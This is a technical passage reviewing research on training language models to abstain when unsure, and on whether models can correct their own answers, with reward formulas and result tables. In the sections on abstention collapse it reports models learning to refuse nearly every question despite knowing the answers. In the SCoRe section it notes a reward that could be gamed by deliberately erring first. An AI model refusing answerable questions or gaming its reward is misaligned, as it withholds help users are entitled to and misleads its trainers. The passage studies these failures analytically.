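Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect on questions that have no answer. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, each followed by an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. To make unanswerable test problems, they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter solvable ones. In one, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out the fact that the numbers start at 1, so many answers are possible. A model with the usual training assumed a set of 18 numbers and answered 37.

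All four models declined fewer unanswerable questions after training. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. The table compares the usual training with training on this mixture. The last column gives accuracy on problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition.

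| Model | Word problems declined | Factual questions declined | Competition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The competition set has only 40 problems, and most losses on the other mathematics tests were smaller. The smallest model hardly learned to decline when trained on this mixture, but it declined to answer about 90% of unanswerable questions when such questions made up 30% of its training.

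Shi and colleagues take the results on factual questions as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Their tests can't establish this, because the factual questions were all unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, and the answerable questions were all mathematical. A model that declined every factual question would have scored just as well.

The reward also doesn't encourage a model to decline when an answer exists but the model lacks it. On an answerable problem, declining and answering wrongly both earn 0, so guessing is still the better choice. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) go further and subtract a point for declining an answerable question, so a model that identifies a question as answerable should always guess. For an unanswerable question, they give 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 if the model correctly identifies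 what is missing. If a problem asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$, the model must point this out to earn the full reward. They report that their model, which has 3 billion parameters, handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. This reward is useful for badly posed questions, but it doesn't encourage a model to decline a question such as when a composer died, which has an answer even if the model lacks it.

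### When an answer is worth the risk

To discourage guessing on answerable questions, a wrong answer has to score less than no answer. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect a score of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

from answering. This is greater than zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If an error loses 3 points, the confidence threshold for answering is 3/4, or 75%. A model that gives its answer a 60% chance of being correct should decline, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. If an error loses 1 point, the threshold is 50% and the same model should answer, for an expected score of 0.2.

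C. K. Chow worked out the theory behind this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. A developer can get the same behaviour without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

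The next table shows how the rule trades answers for safety. It assumes a hypothetical model that is perfectly calibrated and whose confidence is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the questions.

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 75% |
| 9 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 90% |
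| 99 | 99% | 0.995% | 0.005% | 99% |

A model that knew more would be sure of more answers and withhold fewer. With a penalty of $L$, a calibrated model that follows the rule will on average get at most a fraction $1/(1+L)$ of the answers it gives wrong. A limit of one error per million answers requires a penalty of 999,999. No finite penalty brings the limit to zero, because the model would then have to decline every question on which it is less than certain.

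### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether a different scoring rule would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Their method was a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

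The researchers scored the answers with and without a penalty for errors. In half of the conditions they stated the scoring rule in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an "open rubric", and in the other half they didn't mention the scoring. The table gives average scores without and with the check.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, $L=1$ | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, $L=1$ |
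|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. With $L=1$, the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this change, even though it removed about four wrong answers for every correct answer lost.

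When the question stated the rule, the check improved every score. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt the check. But the second column shows that it also improved scores when the question didn't mention the penalty, so most of the incentive comes from the penalty itself. The gains in the third column come from a different procedure. There was no penalty there, which made abstaining pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers without checking whether they agreed.

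Stating the penalty in the question did help the models adjust. Without the check, it raised GPT-5's score under the penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. A stated rule can also show whether a model gives few correct answers because it is cautious or because it lacks the knowledge. On SimpleQA with no stated rule, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. When the question asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

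Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely tell a model how serious an error would be for them. A wrong load limit for a lift is more serious than a wrong guess at an acronym, and a model has to estimate such differences from the question alone.

### A reward with three outcomes

The same scoring rule can serve as a training reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. When a group of sampled responses contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a reward that scores both the same gives every response an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that group. With the three-way reward, the abstentions have a positive advantage, so the model learns to abstain. If the group also contains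 correct answers, the advantage of abstaining shrinks and can turn negative.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Some experiments used retrieval, meaning the models also received documents that a search had found for the question. The table gives averages over the four sets for the three-way reward and for a reward that treats abstentions as errors.

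| Model | Measure | Before training | Abstention counts as error | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no retrieval | Correct | 32.1% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| | Wrong | 53.1% | 63.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama, retrieval | Correct | 37.7% | 52.2% | 44.4% |
| | Wrong | 54.1% | 47.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen, no retrieval | Correct | 22.7% | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| | Wrong | 61.4% | 70.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen, retrieval | Correct | 38.6% | 47.9% | 37.6% |
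| | Wrong | 46.5% | 50.1% | 14.6% |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by well over half in every case. It raised accuracy only for Llama with retrieval, and models trained with it always gave fewer correct answers than those trained with the reward that never favours declining to answer.

Training with the three-way reward also carried over to other kinds of question better than supervised fine-tuning did. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer "I don't know" to the questions it couldn't answer, it went on to decline 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% of them and answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than before training.

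Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns $a$, answering pays when $2p - 1 > a$, so the threshold is $(1+a)/2$. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieval:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

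The researchers prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the highest score for correct minus wrong answers, but that score gives wrong and correct answers equal weight. The model trained with a reward of 0.5 would be better for someone for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good. It gave 6.1 points fewer correct answers and 3.6 points fewer wrong ones than the model trained with a reward of 0. About 63% of the additional answers it withheld would therefore have been right, which is close to what the rule predicts for answers with a confidence between 50% and 75%. The change from a reward of −0.5 to 0 fits the rule less well, since only about 13% of the additional answers withheld would have been right.

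### Rewards that follow the model's knowledge

A fixed reward for abstaining can make a model too cautious. Gao and colleagues therefore designed KARL to set the reward for each question according to the model's current answers. If at least one of the model's sampled answers to a question is correct, a correct answer earns 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer −1. Wei and colleagues had tried a similar idea with labels they prepared before training. It gave no improvement, which they attributed to the labels going out of date as the model learned. KARL instead checks whether the model can answer a question each time the question comes up in training.

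In the first stage of training, half of the questions use the simple reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages the model to find answers it can give. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward. The table compares the methods for Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
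| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL cut wrong answers by 38.6 percentage points, or about 70%, and still gave more correct answers than the untrained model. Compared with the three-way reward, it gave 7.8 more correct answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so it is better if a correct answer earns one point and the penalty for an error is less than 1.5 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, KARL gave 14.4 more correct answers and 19.1 more wrong ones, and the break-even penalty is only 0.75 points. KARL does better for both models on Gao and colleagues' own reliability score, which weights errors differently.

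KARL's reward also treats a question as known if the model gets it right even once in a group of eight answers. If the model gives the right year for the composer 20% of the time, 83% of groups will include it, and in those groups abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer. This does little harm on training questions, because the reward also makes the right year more probable. But the model may have learned to answer new questions when it is only 20% sure.

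### Learning to decline everything

In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, Llama learned to decline every question when trained with the three-way reward. Early in training, groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions greatly outnumbered the other groups that affect abstention, so training mostly made the model more likely to decline. Its accuracy fell, and with batches of 64 it soon reached 100% abstention. Every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

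The opposite mistake, never abstaining, was just as hard to reverse. When Gao and colleagues used only the simple reward in KARL's first stage, the model stopped saying "I don't know". The second stage would have rewarded abstentions, but the model no longer produced any, and it finished with 44.5% of its answers wrong.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analysed the collapse into silence mathematically. Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers a question and does not decline it. The network controls $a$ through a number $v$, with $a = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Suppose that training also includes the usual penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model, whose value of $v$ is $v_0$. Training then changes $v$ in proportion to

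$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[\,p-(1-p)L-\beta(v-v_0)\,\bigr].$$

The first terms in the brackets are the expected score for answering. Developers rely on the last term to pull the model back towards its starting point. The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both, so their effects vanish as the model answers less often and $a$ approaches zero.

If the network could set $v$ separately for each question, this wouldn't matter much, because the model would come close to Chow's rule. But all questions share the same weights. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and an error loses 4.5 points, which puts the threshold at 82%. Answering scores 0.45 on average for the first half and −3.4 for the second, or about −1.5 overall. The best policy is to answer only the first half, for an average of 0.225 over all the questions. But making the model less likely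 to answer any question also raises the average, from −1.5 towards zero. A developer who watches only the average reward will see it improve steadily as the model stops answering questions.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained it on a mix of trivia questions it could answer well and others it mostly got wrong, and the first word fragment of each reply determined whether it answered or refused. On 500 fresh questions it could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the questions it was bad at, and the median stayed at 100%. A single run with the 7B version also collapsed within ten steps, kept refusing for about 6,000 more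 and then partly recovered.

They also found that GRPO can cancel the developer's choice of penalty. Suppose only one of eight replies is an answer and the other seven are abstentions. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of $+\sqrt{7}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{7}$ if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. When answers are this rare, every penalty has the same effect as $L=1$, so the threshold moves to 50%.

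Wei and colleagues' results show that a three-way reward doesn't always lead to collapse. Che and colleagues say collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average, and they suggest that training data with retrieval may not meet this condition. But Wei and colleagues' models didn't collapse even when they worked without retrieval and gave more wrong answers than correct ones before training, so the condition isn't enough to cause collapse. Che and colleagues built their question mixture to meet the condition and tested only one family of models.

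### Training a confidence report

Che and colleagues propose fixing this by no longer training the model to abstain. During training, the model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training, when people use the model.

Damani, Puri and colleagues had already combined rewards for correctness and confidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), under the name RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $Y=1$ for a correct answer and $Y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

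$$R = Y - (Y-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when $c = p$. When $p$ is 60%, for example, the average reward is 0.36 if the model reports 60%, 0.27 if it reports 90% and 0.20 if it reports 100%. Overstating confidence therefore lowers the model's average reward.

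Without the first term, a model could score well by giving wrong answers. Under the Brier score alone, an honest report of 60% confidence receives an average penalty of 0.24, while an obviously false answer given with zero confidence receives none. Che and colleagues show that with equal weights, as in RLCR, a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence initially has no incentive to improve. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, and gave it twice the weight in their experiments.

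Over three runs with this reward, the share of questions on which the smaller Qwen model's confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, so the model did not learn to avoid answering. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its average Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. In the single run with the 7B model, confidence ended above the threshold on 98% of questions, with an accuracy of 94% and a Brier score of 0.05. The researchers read the confidence from the network's internal values with a small added component, and they haven't tested whether a model can learn to state it reliably in words.

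If a model reports its confidence, developers can also use the same model with different thresholds for different uses. A quiz app could show answers with confidence above 50%, and a medical service only those above 99%. With the three-way reward, each threshold needs its own training run.

### Errors the model is sure about

Penalties and confidence reports reduce false statements mainly by withholding answers, so their effectiveness depends on how well the model can identify its wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues' experiment suggests that leading models were still poor at this in early 2026. With penalties of 3 and 9 points stated in the question, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

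The check left many errors too. When the rule was not stated, about 13% of the answers Gemini 3 Pro still gave were wrong, compared with 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. Wei and colleagues found the same limit on questions that almost none of their methods could answer correctly. Their trained model declined 84.5% of these questions and answered the other 15.5% wrongly. Other training methods produced far more wrong answers, in some cases to nearly all of the questions.

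A consistency check catches answers that vary, but a model can repeat the same mistake. If the composer died in 1874 and a model answers 1871 eight times out of ten, it will give that wrong year twice in a row 64% of the time, and the check will accept it. Training a model on its reported confidence can do better if the model learns from many checked examples that its dates for minor composers are often wrong. It can then lower its confidence and withhold the year, but the user still won't learn the correct one.

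## Repeated correction of a model's own answers

In self-correction, a model answers a question, receives a critique that points out possible errors, and then writes a new answer. This process can be repeated. The model's weights don't change, so a correction doesn't help the next person who asks the same question.

The critique can come from the model itself, from another model, or from an outside check, such as a program that runs tests or a person with a reference book. Suppose a model wrongly gives 1871 as the year of a composer's death. Rereading its answer gives it no new evidence about the year. A second model might have learned the right year or the same wrong one, but a reference book would settle the question.

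### Why repetition levels off

Self-correction can level off for the same reason as repeated training, because a round can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose each round repairs a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction $b$ of the right ones. If $a_t$ is the accuracy after round $t$, then

$$a_{t+1} = (1-b)\,a_t + f\,(1-a_t).$$

Accuracy stops changing when a round spoils as many answers as it repairs, so that $b\,a = f(1-a)$. Solving for $a$ gives the limit

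$$a^* = \frac{f}{f+b}.$$

For example, a model might start at 70% accuracy, with each round repairing 30% of its wrong answers ($f = 0.30$) and spoiling 5% of its right ones ($b = 0.05$). The first round repairs 9% of all answers and spoils 3.5%, which raises accuracy to 75.5%. The second raises it to 79.1%. Accuracy approaches a limit of 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%, where each round repairs and spoils the same share of all answers, about 4.3%.

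The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. With the same $f$ and $b$, a model that starts at 95% falls to 91.8% after one round and keeps falling towards 85.7%. The more accurate a model already is, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before a round lowers its accuracy. At 99% accuracy and $f = 0.30$, a round lowers accuracy if it spoils more than about 0.3% of the right answers.

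The formula also uses the same repair rate for all errors. Suppose a model never spoils a right answer, but 30 of its 100 answers are wrong and 10 of those are beyond its ability to repair. If each round repairs 45% of the remaining repairable errors, the first round fixes 9 answers, so $f$ appears to be 30%. The second round fixes about 5 of the remaining 21 wrong answers, so $f$ falls to 24%. Accuracy eventually levels off at 90%, but the formula, with $b = 0$ and $f$ = 30%, predicts 100%.

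### Predicting later rounds from the first

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit and tested it on real models. Their formula for the accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$\text{Acc}_t = \text{Upp} - \alpha^t\,(\text{Upp} - \text{Acc}_0),$$

where $\text{Upp}$ is the limit $f/(f+b)$ and $\alpha = 1 - f - b$. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.65, so each round removes 35% of the remaining distance to the limit. After ten rounds, accuracy would be 85.5%.

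The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on eight datasets of mathematics, programming and general questions, though they didn't try every combination. They estimated $f$ and $b$ from one round, predicted the rest of the accuracy curve, and then ran five rounds in which the model received the question again with its latest answer. Measured accuracy followed the predictions closely and did not rise above the predicted limit. When they replaced Llama 3 8B's first answers with sets that were 0%, 20% and so on up to 100% correct, accuracy always converged to the same level.

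The formula also explains how a bad prompt can do harm. Adding "Are you sure?" made Llama 3 8B replace correct answers to school mathematics problems with wrong ones. The limit dropped below the starting accuracy, so accuracy fell toward that limit with each round.

Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning correction without outside feedback. They base this claim on the accuracy limits they measured, which were not very high and depend on the model, the task and the prompt. The formula alone doesn't justify the claim, since the limit can be well above the starting accuracy.

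They also tested the case $b = 0$ by using the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right, and report that accuracy converged to 100%. But a model that only guesses will also get every question right eventually if someone stops it at the right answer, and on a yes-or-no question it needs at most two different guesses.

### Revising without outside help

An answer key of this kind had already misled earlier research. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined methods that were supposed to show models correcting themselves, some of which had used the key to decide when to stop revising. They had the model answer, review its answer for problems, and answer again, for at most two rounds, both with and without the key.

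| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds without key | With key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, linked factual questions | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

GPT-4's scores come from samples of only 100 or 200 questions, but they changed in the same direction on every test. Other wordings of the request for a review didn't help. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. The common-sense questions were multiple choice with plausible wrong options, and a request to look for problems may have pushed the model towards one of them.

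Critiques from other copies of the same model did worse than a simple vote. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated school mathematics problems for two rounds, they produced nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the debate had helped by making the copies' answers agree, and that the criticism had added nothing.

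The researchers also found that poor instructions for the first answer can make revision look useful. In one task, the model had to write text that met a list of requirements. With the original instructions, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they stated the requirements clearly at the start, the first answer scored 81.8 and revision lowered it to 75.1.

In the 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found such problems in many studies. They found no major work that fairly demonstrated self-correction on general tasks when a model was prompted to critique its own answers. They accepted that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after fine-tuning on large sets of corrections, often more than 100,000 examples.

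The survey attributed the difficulty to the critique step, since models could usually revise an answer well once they had reliable feedback. It also described exceptions where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York can check each name separately, and a model asked to make 24 from four given numbers can redo the arithmetic.

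### Training a model to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers to competition mathematics problems. Before training, asking the model for a second attempt lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections didn't solve this. One version of the model learned to correct a fixed collection of mistakes but got worse at correcting its own, which had changed during training. Another version learned never to change its answer, so its first and second attempts both scored 55.0%.

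Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result. A model can earn the full reward on training problems by answering well the first time and then repeating itself, so it needn't learn to revise. The researchers' method, SCoRe, works against this in two stages. The first stage rewards good second attempts while a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement, so that the reward for the second attempt is

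$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the second attempt earns 3 for repairing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one and −2 for spoiling one.

The total for both attempts is then 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but only 2 for two right answers, so a model could in principle gain by deliberately getting the first one wrong. Accuracy on first attempts rose, so there is no sign that this happened.

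| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired ($f$) | Right answers spoiled ($b$) | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% |

The last three columns follow from the published results. Most of the improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The limits are extrapolations, because Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of correction, and they warn that further rounds may be less effective. A different Gemini model trained with SCoRe solved 52.4% of programming problems on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second.

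After training, SCoRe's models revise their answers without outside help, but their training depended on an answer key for mathematics and on tests for programs. The method therefore doesn't show that a model can learn to correct itself from its own judgement, or how well the skill carries over to questions without such checks, like when the composer died.

### Newer models

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, often seem to check their own working before they answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these checks in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point at which a candidate answer appeared. More than 90% of the passages after a first candidate confirmed the previous one, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate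 made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Many of the confirmed answers were right and needed no repair, so the 2% in these figures is not the share of errors that a model repairs. The figures also leave out corrections made before the first candidate answer, which may matter more. *FoE* (2026), a study of errors in reasoning models, found that 67.1% of the responses to an error within a model's first solution were true corrections. In later solutions, 64.2% were superficial changes that kept the faulty logic and 31.1% were refusals to correct, so at most about 5% were true corrections.

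Other studies report similar results. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek-R1 checked its finished answers, it corrected five, all of which had formatting errors. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none and made three correct answers wrong. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, although harder problems may also lead to longer attempts.

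Training on solutions with more checking helps mainly by improving first answers. Kang, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on solutions that stopped at the first candidate answer or continued to the sixth. Final accuracy was about 4 points higher on average with the longer solutions, but only 0.3 points of this came from better revision.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their own answers once, without tools or outside feedback, and found clear gains on some tasks. By contrast, *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles, described self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable. The table gives some of Stav and colleagues' results, with $f$, $b$ and the implied limit calculated from them.

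| Test and model | Before → after | $f$ | $b$ | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| Open reasoning problems, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.9% → 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Expert questions, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% | 22% |
| Expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% | 37% |

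In the first test, the model has to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Across the five models, revision removed an average of 66% of the errors on this test, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

On the expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no such check. DeepSeek V3.1 changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones but still improved, because it had so few right answers to begin with. Further rounds of correction would soon stop helping. The implied limits are rough estimates, based on one round and on the assumption that all errors are equally easy to correct.

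Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate each kind of reasoning problem in their tests on how easy its answers were to check and how much reasoning it needed. Revision helped more on problems with higher ratings, and did little or no good on tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films.

These results overturn the broad claim that models can't correct their own reasoning, but they support the explanation given for it, that models are poor judges of answers they can't easily check. The researchers compared correction only with a single first answer. They didn't test whether a vote among several independent answers would have done as well for the same amount of computation, a comparison that debate had failed.

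### When good feedback is not enough

If the critique is the main difficulty, a model that receives excellent critiques should correct nearly all its errors. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. When a model answered a problem incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique with access to the right answer, a full solution where one existed, and the history of earlier attempts. It was not allowed to reveal the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared anyway. The model could make up to ten attempts at each problem.

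The researchers kept every right answer, so $b$ was zero and accuracy could not fall. It usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then slowed. The researchers compared the models' accuracy with a ceiling, the accuracy of an ideal model that used all the feedback fully. On competition mathematics problems from AIME, even the best models finished 15–25% below the ceiling. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they finished 3–8% below it.

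With detailed critiques, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, which was 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 still hadn't solved after ten rounds. On a sample, human judges agreed with 96% of its classifications. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for Claude 3.7 and the second for the version with extended thinking.

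| Test | Model didn't use good feedback | Feedback was poor | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 64.6% / 62.8% | 28.0% / 30.8% | 7.4% / 6.4% |
| GPQA (science) | 100% / 85.7% | 0% / 14.3% | 0% / 0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.4% / 71.7% | 25.0% / 28.3% | 2.6% / 0% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Some of these percentages are probably based on very few problems. AIME 2024 has only 30, and 85.7% could be six out of seven. The trivia results are also hard to interpret, because a critique that isn't allowed to reveal the answer can't supply a fact the model lacks. A model that never learned when the composer died may still have to guess the year, even with the best advice on how to find it.

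On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options after being told that those options were wrong. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because a model that ruled out each rejected option would solve any four-option question by its fourth attempt, even without knowing the answer.

Jiang and colleagues tried to break this pattern by making the models' answers more random and by discarding answers they had already given. Discarding old answers helped, but accuracy stayed below the ceiling. They found no clear link between a model's failure to use feedback and its confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models repeatedly failed on different questions, so passing a question that one model keeps getting wrong to another might correct some of the remaining errors.

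The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use feedback better. The results still show that accuracy may not reach 100% even after ten rounds of correction with an answer key that prevents models from changing correct answers to wrong ones.

### Training on a model's own judgements

Developers can also use self-correction to train a model. A developer has a model answer many questions, uses the same model to judge the answers, and fine-tunes it on the answers rated as good. This needs no answer key or human raters, so the developer can repeat it cheaply on any subject.

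Whether it helps depends on how well the model judges. Suppose a share $p$ of its answers to a question are right, and that it approves right answers with probability $u$ and wrong ones with probability $v$. Among the approved answers, the share that is right is

$$p' = \frac{pu}{pu + (1-p)v}.$$

This is greater than $p$ only if $u > v$. If the fine-tuned model gives right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the approved answers, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by $u/v$.

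In the composer example, the model gives the correct year, 1874, in 20% of its answers and 1871 in the other 80%. If it judges those answers from the same belief that produced them, it might approve 1874 20% of the time and 1871 80% of the time. The share of right answers then falls from 20% to 5.9% after one round, and to 1.5% after a second if the model judges the same way. On another question, where the model starts out right 80% of the time, the same process raises the share to 94.1% and then 98.5%. Across equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy stays at 50%, while the model becomes more certain of its most common answer to each question, even when that answer is wrong.

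A model that judges answers better than it produces them can improve over repeated rounds. With $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.3$, the share of right answers rises from 20% to 43%, 69% and then 87% over three rounds. But $v$ is an average over different mistakes. If the model approves one particular mistake as often as the right answer, that mistake becomes more common along with the right answer, and more rounds won't remove it.

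Models are most likely to judge answers better than they produce them on tasks where answers are easy to check, such as the logical formulas. According to Kamoi and colleagues, recognising errors is easier than avoiding them only on such tasks. A model can check a fact such as the composer's death only against its own memory. A developer can let the judge consult a source, but then the improvement comes from the source, and the model can learn only what the source covers. There are also proofs about when automatic error detection is possible.

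## What the impossibility theorems prove

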